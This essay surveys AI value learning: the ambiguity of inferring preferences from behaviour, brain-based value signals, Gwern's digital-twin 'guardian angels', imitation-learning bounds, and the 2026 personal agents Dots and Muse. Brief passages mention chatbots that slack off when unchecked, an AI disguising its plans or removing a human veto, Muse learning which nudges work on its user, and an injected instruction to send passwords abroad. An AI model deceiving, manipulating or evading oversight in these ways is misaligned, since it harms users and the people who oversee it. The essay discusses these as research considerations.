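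An AI that looked for the simplest explanation could settle on any of these. Simplicity also doesn't rule out a more worrying explanation, which takes the one a sensible friend would give, reverses the sign of the reward function, and adds an instruction to the planner to reverse it back. This program is barely longer and produces the same behaviour, but an AI that maximised the new reward function would work against the woman in everything.

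Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Any full description of behaviour has to include the size of that effect. A sensible explanation also has to specify how much of each price was bias, and people disagree about such things. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

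The main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were as short as the degenerate ones, simplicity would not single it out. A more serious limitation is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stood for the sensible explanation, but the designer would need to know that explanation already.

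An AI can predict people's behavior accurately without learning which outcomes they want and which they want to avoid. There is good reason to expect it to find goal-like structure in people, because goals are useful for prediction. When hockey teams change ends, for example, knowing that each team wants the puck in the other's net is far more useful than a list of past movements. But a team that hated scoring and planned backwards would make the same moves.

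### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Nobody believes that the dieter is perfectly anti-rational, so suppose someone gives the AI the right kind of planner. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose well apart from some randomness, and this assumption can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The assumption is fairly safe for drivers because they know their roads, repeat their journeys and mostly want to reach their destination.

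Even then, the reward function is not unique. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what remains ambiguous when the planner and the workings of the environment are both known. For any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, the rewards

$$r(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

produce exactly the same behaviour, however much data the AI has. Here $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is the discount on the future. Leaving discounting aside, it is like charging the traveller ten points for walking into an airport lounge and refunding them when she leaves. Her best plan doesn't change. But if the lounge door starts to jam, she may pay for walking towards it and never get a refund. The two reward functions then give different advice, so the ambiguity is harmless only while the world works as it did before.

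*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general environments. It also includes another kind of ambiguity, since the reward function can take any value in situations that never occur. This matters for a powerful assistant because part of its purpose is to create situations the person has never been in.

The ambiguity gets worse when the planner is short-sighted in the way many psychologists think people are. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership scores −1, exercising scores −16 and enjoying the benefits scores 30. The person divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. At home, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = +1$, so she buys the membership.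 At the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home.

Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy. This limit is stronger than the one in the lounge example, where the best plan stayed the same as long as the environment did. It is also unclear which policy is best, because the woman wants to exercise when she is at home but not when she is at the gym, and an assistant has to decide which preference to serve.

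Other recent papers relax or question different assumptions. Most methods treat a person's behaviour as fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who value some things only because they lead to others. If the traveller collects air miles to visit her father, an AI might conclude that she wants the miles for their own sake and never let her spend any. The paper uses a small formal example to prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead the AI to a policy that performs very badly under the person's real reward function.

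The dieter's beliefs are also unknown. She may have eaten the cake because she thought it was sugar-free. An assistant that concluded she wanted sugar would keep serving her the cake after she had read the label. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how uncertain an agent's model of the world remains when an observer sees only the agent's behaviour, and how this limits predictions about what the agent will do when circumstances change.

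### What an open brain adds

So far the AI has had only black-box access, which means knowing a system's output for each input. White-box access means also knowing the algorithm that produces the output. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which knowing the algorithm makes a difference.

Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob could beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She calls in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

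Alice's algorithm could show whether she wants money or Bob. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half, she seems to want Bob. Both algorithms can lead to the same call, but a brain scan might detect the difference between them. This is the best argument that brain data could teach an AI something about values that behaviour cannot.

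However, the example works because the programmer has given the variables helpful names, such as "Bob's behaviour" and "chance of winning", and neurons have no such names. If every name were replaced with a random string, the observer would have a diagram of boxes and arrows with meaningless labels. If two boxes both receive information and feed into action, the observer could label either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences". The observer could also label nearly the whole diagram "action selection" and reduce the preferences to a wire that passes signals along, which would recreate the planner that ignores its reward function.

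A scanner might find one circuit in the dieter's brain that pushes her to reach for cake when she sees it, and another that holds her back when she remembers her diet. One observer might call the diet circuit her values and the craving a fault, while another might call the craving her real desire and the diet a fear of other people's opinions. These observers could give the assistant opposite instructions even if they agreed about what every neuron does.

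To choose between them, the AI needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a person's real values. Observation alone cannot supply one. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that regret is bad, or that what people say about their values should mostly agree with what they do. Another possible assumption is that values change more slowly than beliefs. Each would help the AI label the circuits, and white-box access makes these assumptions more useful because the AI can apply them to the brain's mechanisms as well as to the person's actions.

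### Whether the brain contains a value signal

The labelling would be much easier if the brain recorded the worth of each option on a single scale, in a known place. Many neuroscientists think it does something like this, and their main candidates for the place are the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The activity of many neurons there rises or falls with the value of what is on offer. This activity reflects the size of a reward and the effort of getting it, can change when an animal is full, and often predicts which option the animal will take.

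Ballesta, Shi and colleagues reported that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex help cause choices as well as accompany them (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, 2020). Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa later linked the same region to comparing values (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, 2022).

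Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain routinely uses a "common currency" to value apples, oranges, money and rest. They accept that it can work out values on a single scale when it has to. But someone looking for a flat may compare the rents, then the neighbourhoods, without ever combining them into one score.

Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings of value-related neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. In the study that first found these neurons, the response to an option was weak when the alternative was better and strong when the alternative was worse. Some later studies found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv say most show this dependence on the alternatives. Such a signal reflects a preference between two things, which an observer could already see from the choice. Most neurons in the region also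 show no relation to value, and those that do might encode which option is present instead of how good it is.

Hayden and Niv propose testing whether neurons encode value on a true scale. If they do, two 0.05 ml offers of juice presented together should produce about the same activity as a single 0.10 ml offer. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. They add that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes when experimenters shift people's preferences by methods that should not change what the goods are worth.

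Their alternative is that the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose that four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that learns this way may end up giving them strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, because it has settled on one of the two best actions. It chooses perfectly, but someone reading those strengths would conclude that the fourth action was worthless. A human experiment supports this idea. Participants learned which of two rewarding options was better and which of two punishing options was less bad. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the milder punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one, which had been the better option in its own pair.

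The causal evidence weakens the suggestion that orbitofrontal activity is a by-product, but it doesn't show that the activity is a common currency, because a code for relative preference could also help to cause choices. This dispute matters less for value learning than it might seem. Even if the brain has a common value signal, that signal drives choice, so at the party it would be stronger for the cake. The woman's short-sightedness may already be part of it. An AI that maximised the signal would put what she wanted at the party ahead of what she wanted when she asked her flatmate to hide the biscuits.

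### Values as learned words

What people usually call "values", such as honesty, health or loyalty, may depend on quite different brain machinery from basic rewards. One speculative hypothesis is that values are mostly verbal concepts people absorb from their culture. The brain learns language partly by predicting it, as a language model does, and concepts that often occur together end up close together in its internal map. Praise and blame attach good or bad feelings to some of these concepts, and the feelings spread to nearby ones. Hunger, comfort and other basic rewards train habits by a partly separate route. This would explain why people sincerely hold values they often fail to act on, and why repeating a political slogan can change what they approve of.

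If this is right, an AI can learn most of the relevant concepts from text, without a scanner. A language model already represents the concept of "healthy eating" in detail. Brain data might still show how strongly one woman associates being good with health, compared with pleasure or good company.

But the hypothesis doesn't remove the need for a normative assumption. The dieter would have a verbal ideal, a habit and an appetite, each with its own history. Anyone who counts only the verbal ideal as a value has already assumed that the diet reflects what she really wants. That assumption may be right, but the dieter could have absorbed the ideal from advertisements for diet pills, in which case her appetite might be the better guide.

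The ideals also may not fit together. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether a single reward function can represent human values, because some values may be impossible to measure on one scale. If so, the AI would be looking for a reward function that the person does not have.

### Why people can read each other anyway

People work out each other's values every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong attributes these assumptions to an evolved "empathy machine", which models others by treating them as similar to oneself. Its conclusions feel like plain facts because almost everyone has the same machine. An AI without it could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and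 Armstrong claims that "It would not be wrong."

A commenter called Veedrac rejects this last step. Temperature is real even though someone could invent a scale on which hotter objects get lower numbers. Likewise, Veedrac argues, there is an objective sense in which people like some things and dislike others, because liking is a state they are in. Armstrong answers that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which is enough for human purposes, but that a generic outside observer would not attribute any particular preferences to them.

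Veedrac seems to have the stronger argument about the most extreme cases. If enjoyment and suffering are distinct brain states, a good enough scanner could tell the cake lover from the cake hater, and the reversed reward function would lose most of its plausibility. This still assumes that enjoyment counts in favour of something, but few people would dispute that. The scanner would be less helpful with the choice an assistant would actually face, between the cake lover and the short-sighted dieter, because both enjoy the cake.

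An AI might be able to learn the shared assumptions from people's judgements of one another. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of remarks such as "he ate it although he knew he would regret it". These remarks are labelled examples of the split between values and errors, and predicting them is an ordinary learning task. Current chatbots are trained on huge amounts of such text and would readily describe the dieter as short-sighted. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that someone has to tell the AI to treat these judgements as a guide to what people want, and a short instruction is enough to do that.

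A good test would be to label a few clear errors, such as people letting their social security numbers influence the prices they offer, and see whether the AI then sorted new cases as people do. A few labels may be enough, but values and errors may also be too entangled for this to work. Racial bias, for instance, looks more like a preference than an arithmetic mistake does, so an AI that had learned from arithmetic mistakes might count it among a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one promising early attempt, in which a learned planner starts out close to rational and then adapts to the behaviour of an agent that makes systematic errors.

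Even complete success would give the AI only the judgements that people actually make. Those judgements are inconsistent, reflect biases that people don't notice in themselves, and can change with the order of the questions. They are also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a powerful assistant would need them most.

### Armstrong's programme for building a reward function

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to write down suitable assumptions. He explains the plan in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*. His central assumption is that a person's preferences lie in her internal models, the small mental pictures in which she compares possibilities and marks one as better. For example, someone planning to see a film might picture going alone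 and going with a friend, and prefer the second. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it covers one narrow choice and leaves out the rest of the world.

The theorem does not rule this out, because the plan looks inside the person instead of relying on her behaviour. Nothing in the brain requires us to identify preferences with internal models, so doing so is itself a normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable because it allows that people may lie about their preferences and act against them.

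The next step is to combine thousands of partial preferences into one reward function. By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world, giving stronger ones more weight. Preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so he combines them so that none is sacrificed too heavily. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these can change the weights. Suppose the dieter's craving counts +4 towards eating the cake and the thought of tomorrow's shame counts −3, for a total of +1 in favour of eating. If she also wants cravings to have less power over her, and this halves the craving's weight, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, against eating.

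Armstrong aims for an adequate result instead of an ideal one. He distrusts methods that let a person's values develop until they are fully consistent, because the final values could be very far from her original ones. He also wants the result to be robust, so that small changes to the procedure never lead to disaster. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences, which suggested a cleaner way of combining them. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but the preferences of an invented agent are already labelled.

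With a real person, the AI would have to find the internal models in her brain and work out what they are about, including which activity stands for "cake", which for "I" and which for "would be better". Existing decoders can turn attempted speech into words and reconstruct pictures that a person is looking at, but they don't show which of two imagined outcomes she judges to be better. Armstrong thinks finding the models is the more important half of the project, although most of the debate is about the rules for combining them.

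Many of the models may also not exist until someone asks, as with the traveller's wish for a stopover, so a brain scan would not find them. Armstrong plans to use short hypothetical questions that disturb her as little as possible, since a long conversation could create the preference it was supposed to discover. So even with full access to her brain, the AI would have to ask her questions, and its choice of questions would affect what it found.

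## Learning one person through imitation and questions

If an AI would still have to question the traveller after reading her whole brain, it could start with the questions, without scanning her brain. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* is the most detailed plan for doing this. Each person would get a digital twin, a model that has learned to answer and choose as that person would, and the twin would act on her behalf. Gwern began the essay in December 2025, gave it a confidence rating of "possible", and has since founded a start-up to build such twins.

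Gwern was partly motivated by trying to ring his great-aunt and repeatedly reaching a full voicemail box. She no longer trusted herself to recognise scams, so her daughter was screening everything. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years, once AI systems run the scams, and wants an AI that could screen things for him. He also wants to become a hundred times as productive. For both purposes, the AI would need to know what one particular person would agree to.

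### From the archive to the first question

The process starts with a large language model that can write like many different people and doesn't default to the manner of a polite assistant. It trains on whatever the person has written or saved, such as emails, chat logs and notes, by learning to predict what comes next. Gwern reasons that a model cannot predict the person's words well without learning a good deal about what they like and believe.

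Suppose the twin then has to book the trip to Washington, and three slightly different copies of it each propose an itinerary. Gwern wants several copies (an ensemble) because measuring uncertainty by their disagreement takes fairly little compute. Two copies choose the shortest route. The third gives weight to an old email in which the traveller's father asked when he would see her, so it proposes two days in Los Angeles. Because the copies disagree, the system asks her. She replies that she would love the stopover if it adds less than $200, and the twin trains on her reply at once, so it should not have to ask again next spring.

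Gwern's method for this last step is dynamic evaluation. An ordinary chatbot has frozen weights, which means that the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour stop changing when its maker finishes training it. Anything it later learns about a user has to fit into its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. Under dynamic evaluation the weights $w$ keep changing. After each new token $x_{t+1}$ (a word or part of a word), they move slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely:

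$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w \log p_{w_t}(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Language models are first trained with much the same rule, but here the updates continue after that training ends. Researchers routinely did this in the 2010s with recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model. Gwern expects it to help most with people who differ most from the model's original training data.

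A twin costs at least three times as much to run as a frozen model, because it also has to work out how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much computing as making the prediction. Gwern estimates that an ensemble of three costs more than six times as much as a frozen model, though his own rule of thumb implies nine times. He advises designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and hopes that smaller models and falling costs will make it affordable.

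Constant training can also erase old skills. Gwern considers this problem largely solved, because mixing in a little old data prevents most of the forgetting. A harder problem is that models often use a fact less well when it comes from training than when it is in the prompt. After training on the sentence "Her father lives in Los Angeles", a model may be able to say where her father lives but not whom she could visit in Los Angeles. Gwern suggests having the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about each document, then training it on those as well. But the problem weakens his case against frozen chatbots. A prompt can't hold everything about a person's life, but it is often the better place for the facts that fit.

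### Choosing what to ask

A complete diary of someone's life would teach an AI less than its length suggests, because most days are similar and people spend little time doing unusual things or considering strange hypotheticals. Gwern therefore relies on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to get answers for.

Suppose the traveller would pay a fixed extra amount for a direct flight, somewhere between $0 and $1,024. The twin could ask about $512, then keep asking about the middle of the remaining range. Ten such questions would narrow the amount to a $1 range, while ten at random prices would leave a range of about $170 on average. Gwern says that, in general, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of random examples but can shrink exponentially when the learner chooses the examples well.

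The traveller is unlikely to have such a fixed limit. She might pay $300 late at night and $150 after lunch, and a single careless answer would permanently send this search into the wrong half. Active learning can allow for noisy answers by repeating questions, but this makes it somewhat slower.

Gwern uses a rough version of this with ordinary chatbots. His "interview prompt" has a model analyse an essay, think of many questions for its author, draft several answers the author might give to each, and then pick the most interesting question. The questions are often hard enough that he needs a break after answering. Armstrong wanted short questions that disturb a person as little as possible. Gwern's are close to the opposite, so some of the preferences they bring out probably formed while he was answering.

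Gwern guesses that the main differences between people in personality and moral values amount to perhaps kilobits of information. At one bit per yes-or-no answer, a single kilobit would take a thousand questions, although a paragraph of explanation can carry much more than one bit. He wants the twin to ask most of its questions early and then continue with a few difficult ones a day, because he regards a twin that never asks as untrustworthy.

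### The case against frozen chatbots

Gwern has tried for years to get chatbots to help with his writing, and he complains about more than their lack of memory. Companies train one assistant personality for everyone, which he thinks destroys much of a model's range. In his judgement, GPT-3 had a better grasp of him in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model is far more intelligent and had access to far more of his writing. He also finds that chatbots put in little effort when nobody can check the answer, and that they respond to a correction with the smallest fix that will do. The correction is lost when the session ends, so users learn that teaching a chatbot is a waste of time.

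He also thinks that a general assistant is hard to secure because it has to be ready to work for anybody, and an instruction to send a file of passwords to a Russian address would make sense for some user. The traveller's twin works only for her, so it would treat the instruction as she would treat it in an email, and delete it. Gwern offers this as speculation, and the example of his great-aunt is a good reason to doubt it. A faithful twin would fall for the same scams she does, whereas her daughter protects her by having different judgement. Gwern wants twins to produce what their users would produce "but with higher quality", so the great-aunt's twin might recognise a scam after all. In that case, the model's general knowledge would be protecting her, and the imitation would contribute little.

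Gwern claims that a guardian angel "weakly solves the principal-agent problem", which arises when a person (the principal) relies on someone (the agent) who has other interests and knows things the principal can't check. An estate agent, for example, may gain more from a quick sale than from a good price. Gwern's solution is to make the principal and the agent as nearly identical as possible. The user would decide only what is worth doing, because reviewing every step would slow the whole system to her pace.

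An assistance game assumes that the human and the robot have the same reward function. Here, training the model to predict has to produce that shared reward function. Gwern himself remarks, about chatbots, that an AI that understands someone doesn't necessarily care about them. For guardian angels, he answers that the person's character would be in the weights, so the twin would do the right things for the right reasons. That may be true of a model that has only ever imitated one person, but he gives no test to distinguish a model that acts for those reasons from one that imitates her for some other reason.

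The word "weakly" reflects several limits that Gwern acknowledges. He says that guardian angels cannot solve the larger problem of AI alignment and probably could not oversee millions of superintelligent systems working on their own. He expects the angels to reach more than 99% autonomy, with the person handling the remainder. Their values may drift, as long as the drift is too slow to matter within one lifetime. He also says that a person could trust a good twin as much as she trusts herself, but that offers little reassurance to someone who doubts her own self-control.

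### Why correction beats copying

Gwern's optimism about frequent questions rests partly on a result from robotics. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two ways to learn from an expert. A passive copier studies recordings of the expert and then acts alone. Their own method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

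1. The learner acts, with the expert sometimes taking over in early rounds.
2. The expert says what she would have done in each situation that came up.
3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier ones and retrains.

The copier learns only from recordings of situations the expert gets into. A good driver never drifts onto the verge, so recordings of her driving don't show how to steer back. One mistake puts the copier in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

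Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the copier picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, then

$$J(\text{copier}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

This is a worst case, but a real one, since in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. For a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it gets into itself, which is what DAgger trains for, the bound is

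$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's own guarantee also includes a constant that does not grow with $T$.

With an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a task of $T = 100$ steps, the copier's bound is $T^2\epsilon = 100$. The total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so this bound is uninformative. The corrected learner's bound is $uT\epsilon = u$. If recovering from a mistake loses 5 points, the expected extra loss is at most 5. But if one mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ is about 100 and the corrected learner's bound is no better than the copier's.

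Over 100 steps, a copier that goes wrong on 1% of steps and never recovers spends about 37 steps lost on average, while a learner with the same error rate that recovers at once averages one mistake. For the traveller's twin, a bad seat is a mistake with a low $u$, because she can usually change it. A non-refundable ticket has a high $u$, so the twin should ask before buying one even if it is fairly sure.

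It is less clear how much of this carries over to a guardian angel. DAgger's expert has to label every step the learner takes. For a finite amount of data, one version of the guarantee requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. With $u = 1$ and $T = 100$, that is 10,000 rounds of 100 answers each, or a million answers. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would reduce this a lot, and learners often need far less than their guarantees require. The method also beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* Still, nobody wants to approve every step their twin takes. Gwern's twin would ask only when it was unsure, and DAgger's theorem doesn't cover a learner that skips questions. If all three copies of the twin were confidently wrong about Los Angeles, the twin wouldn't ask the traveller about it.

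The guarantee is also relative to the best policy the model can represent. If no setting of the weights captures the traveller's taste in hotels, more questions will not overcome that limit. The guarantee is relative to the expert too, whose action counts as correct by definition. When the dieter eats the cake, DAgger labels that action as correct, so a perfect learner would copy it.

Gwern could say more about one advantage of this. The bound holds for any cost function between 0 and 1, including one that describes what the dieter truly values. The learner can therefore do almost as well by her values as she would have done herself, without knowing what they are. It never has to separate her values from her errors, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem isn't a problem for it. This is true only while the twin imitates her. But Gwern wants essays like his own but better, and a booking agent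 that improves on the traveller's late-night habits would be more useful than one that repeats them. To improve on her, the twin has to decide which of her habits are mistakes, and the theorem becomes a problem again.

### How well twins predict people

Social scientists have built digital twins of thousands of people, mainly to try out surveys and experiments. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, played games for real money, and repeated the measures two weeks later. The model's main task was to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld the answer to each question from the model.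 The project's current figures come mostly from simulations with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the prediction | Match with the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller open model, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
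| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer already scores 59.3%, and the participants themselves score only 79.5%. The best twin without special training closes about two-thirds of that 20-point gap. This is a respectable result for a model with frozen weights, and it counts against Gwern's view that such models can't learn what an individual is like. There is also some support for training, which raised the smaller model's score from 69.0% to 75.2% with the same interview and surveys. But that model was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so its improvement doesn't show that continual training on one person would help.

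*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a larger dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions over four waves, taking 2.4 hours on average. The questions include personality and reasoning tests, economic choices and a pricing survey. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built on this dataset match individual answers about 72% of the time. That is 88% of the rate at which people match their own answers on a retest, which implies that people match themselves about 82% of the time.

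*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a follow-up with new questions, in which each twin's prompt contained all of its human's earlier answers. Park and colleagues checked for several distortions found in this line of work, including the possibility that a twin is hardly individual at all. Their demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time, and with the actual person only 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys added, the twins agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

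Interview length mattered surprisingly little. The interview twins still scored 67.1% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. This fits Gwern's guess that people differ in fairly compact ways. It may also mean that survey questions test only the compact part, and that the harder things his questions are meant to uncover would not show up in the score.

The results from the games are more worrying for value learning. In one game, a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. Across the five games, the twins with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and the players differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A two-hour life-story interview gave Claude no advantage over demographic details, and its choices were too close to those of someone who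 only wants to earn as much as possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

So a twin can predict well what a woman says about generosity and still predict badly how generous she will be. It isn't obvious whether an AI should learn what she says or what she does. The interview may record her ideals and the game her habits, or the interview may record what she likes to tell strangers. Accuracy scores can't settle this, just as they couldn't in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. The retest adds to the problem, since people changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks. A twin with a perfect score would reproduce all the first answers, including those the person no longer stood by.

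The scores are also far from the 1% error rate in the worked example. The best Claude twin fell 6.7 points short of people's agreement with themselves. Survey answers aren't actions, but if 6.7% were the error rate for actions, pure copying would have no useful guarantee after about 15 steps. These twins also received all their information at once and never asked a question, so their scores are best read as a guide to where a guardian angel would start, before any correction.

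In the summer of 2026, Gwern began exploring a prototype twin with himself as the only test subject. The "Gwern Branwen Transformer" would be a mid-sized model trained on about a gigabyte of his writing, including more than a million chat messages. He would be encouraged if it could turn a one-sentence idea into an essay he could publish without heavy revision. He argues that outsiders can't judge a twin, because only the user knows whether the result is what she would have said, "but better". Relying on the user's judgment seems risky, because Ellis and Huang's participants could not tell which of two AI copies represented them better, and people tend to rate flattery highly. Gwern's other tests, such as how well the twin predicts writing it hasn't seen, seem safer, but they can only measure imitation.

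### The personal agents of late 2026

Two products that went on sale in September 2026 sound much like guardian angels. A heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes its Dots agents as "an extension of you". OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, says a dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and works around the clock. It learns from feedback what its user prefers, how she thinks and what standard of work she expects. Ideally, it delivers work before she thinks to ask for it, as though she had finished it herself.

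Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a similar agent that learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the person. Based on Muse's internal instructions, TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that every hour Muse updates its files on the user and the people she mentions, and every night it analyses the day's conversations. It also tries to infer goals that she has "not said out loud". Meta did not dispute these findings.

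The biggest technical difference between these products and Gwern's proposal is where they store knowledge of the person. Muse keeps its notes in text files that users can open. A dot starts from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and The Decoder describes that memory as a prose profile, with sections such as work and travel, that updates itself from conversations. Both products seem to give a shared model a written profile to read, whereas Gwern wants the knowledge stored in the model's weights. He has called earlier memory features laughably simplistic, but they have since improved. In a test, the latest version of ChatGPT's memory took users' preferences into account 71.3% of the time, up from 31.4%. A written profile also has an advantage that Gwern doesn't discuss, which is that the traveller can read it and delete a wrong line, as she couldn't with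 a billion weights.

Dots mostly ask questions to get permission. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy, and requests a refund once she approves. Asking her prevents an unwanted request but teaches the dot very little about her, because almost anyone would say yes. Gwern's twin would ask only when it could not guess the answer.

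Muse departs further from his design. Its instructions include the line "You are becoming someone", so it has a character of its own instead of its user's. It also learns which prompts work on its user. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. Meta collects such lessons, with names removed, to improve the product. According to TIME, Meta says each person controls how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. Gwern's principle of "mental sovereignty" would still rule out nudges that don't derive from the user's own wishes. An agent could learn from the traveller's late-night bookings that she is tired at that hour and would choose differently in the morning, or that it is a good time to sell her something.

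## Making the person a working part of the system

Other designs give the traveller herself a job in the system, rather than having a digital twin stand in for her. niplav, who found no clear account of what merging with an AI would involve, considered having the person score outcomes, do part of the thinking, or override the AI's decisions.

### Three jobs for a person

In the scoring design, the AI shows the traveller descriptions of possible outcomes, and a brain-computer interface scores each one by how desirable she finds it. The AI then looks for actions that will probably lead to the outcomes with the highest scores. niplav adds that the interface might let her follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and object to a bad line of thought, such as an attempt to disguise its plans.

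She scores descriptions of itineraries rather than the trips themselves, so an AI that searches through a million itineraries for the one she likes best will tend to find one that sounds better than it is. The AI also can't show her all of them, so it has to predict most of her scores, which means modelling her again.

The thinking design uses a person in place of the parts of an AI that are most likely to go wrong. Long-term planning is niplav's main candidate. The traveller would receive a summary of the situation and return a plan, such as "Washington by Friday, after two days in Los Angeles", and the AI would handle only the short-term steps. Alternatively, she could be the part that understands people. If humanity decided that AIs should not build models of humans, the AI would have to ask her, for example, how her father would react to a surprise visit.

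Both versions need a clean division of labour between the person and the AI, which may not exist. For example, an AI that books flights months ahead has to do some long-term planning itself, and one that asks people about other people all day collects the data it would need to model people.

The simplest design lets the traveller override the AI. The traveller receives the AI's intended action and either permits it or substitutes a different one. niplav also mentions a variant in which the AI draws its policy directly from some part of the brain. A veto works only as well as the traveller can spot bad actions in time, and an AI with goals of its own would have a reason to take the veto away.

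### Steering a model that has no goals

The reason to remove her disappears if the AI has no goals. This is the idea behind *Cyborgism*, a 2023 post that offers alignment researchers an alternative to handing their work to automated assistants. It recommends using a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not trained further to be an assistant. The post calls such a model a simulator. Given half a detective story, it continues with whatever would plausibly come next, without aiming at any particular ending. The human supplies the direction and, according to the post, is "the only one steering" in a true cyborg.

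The main tool for this is Loom, which the researcher janus built. The user writes an opening, and Loom displays the model's continuations as branches of a tree. The user picks a branch, may change a few words, and asks for more continuations from there, or returns to an earlier branch if the text stops being interesting. In an appendix to the post, janus describes generating from a handful to a hundred or more continuations at a time, and choosing again within about a paragraph. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long. janus wrote very little of it by hand but still felt able to steer the text anywhere.

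Choosing one of five continuations conveys at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information, and choosing one of a hundred conveys at most 6.6. A paragraph of English contains hundreds of bits, at the classic estimate of about one bit per letter, so nearly all the detail comes from the model. A few well-placed choices can still decide where a text ends up, but they can't control everything about it at once, as janus also noticed. The model's tendencies determine whatever the user isn't selecting for.

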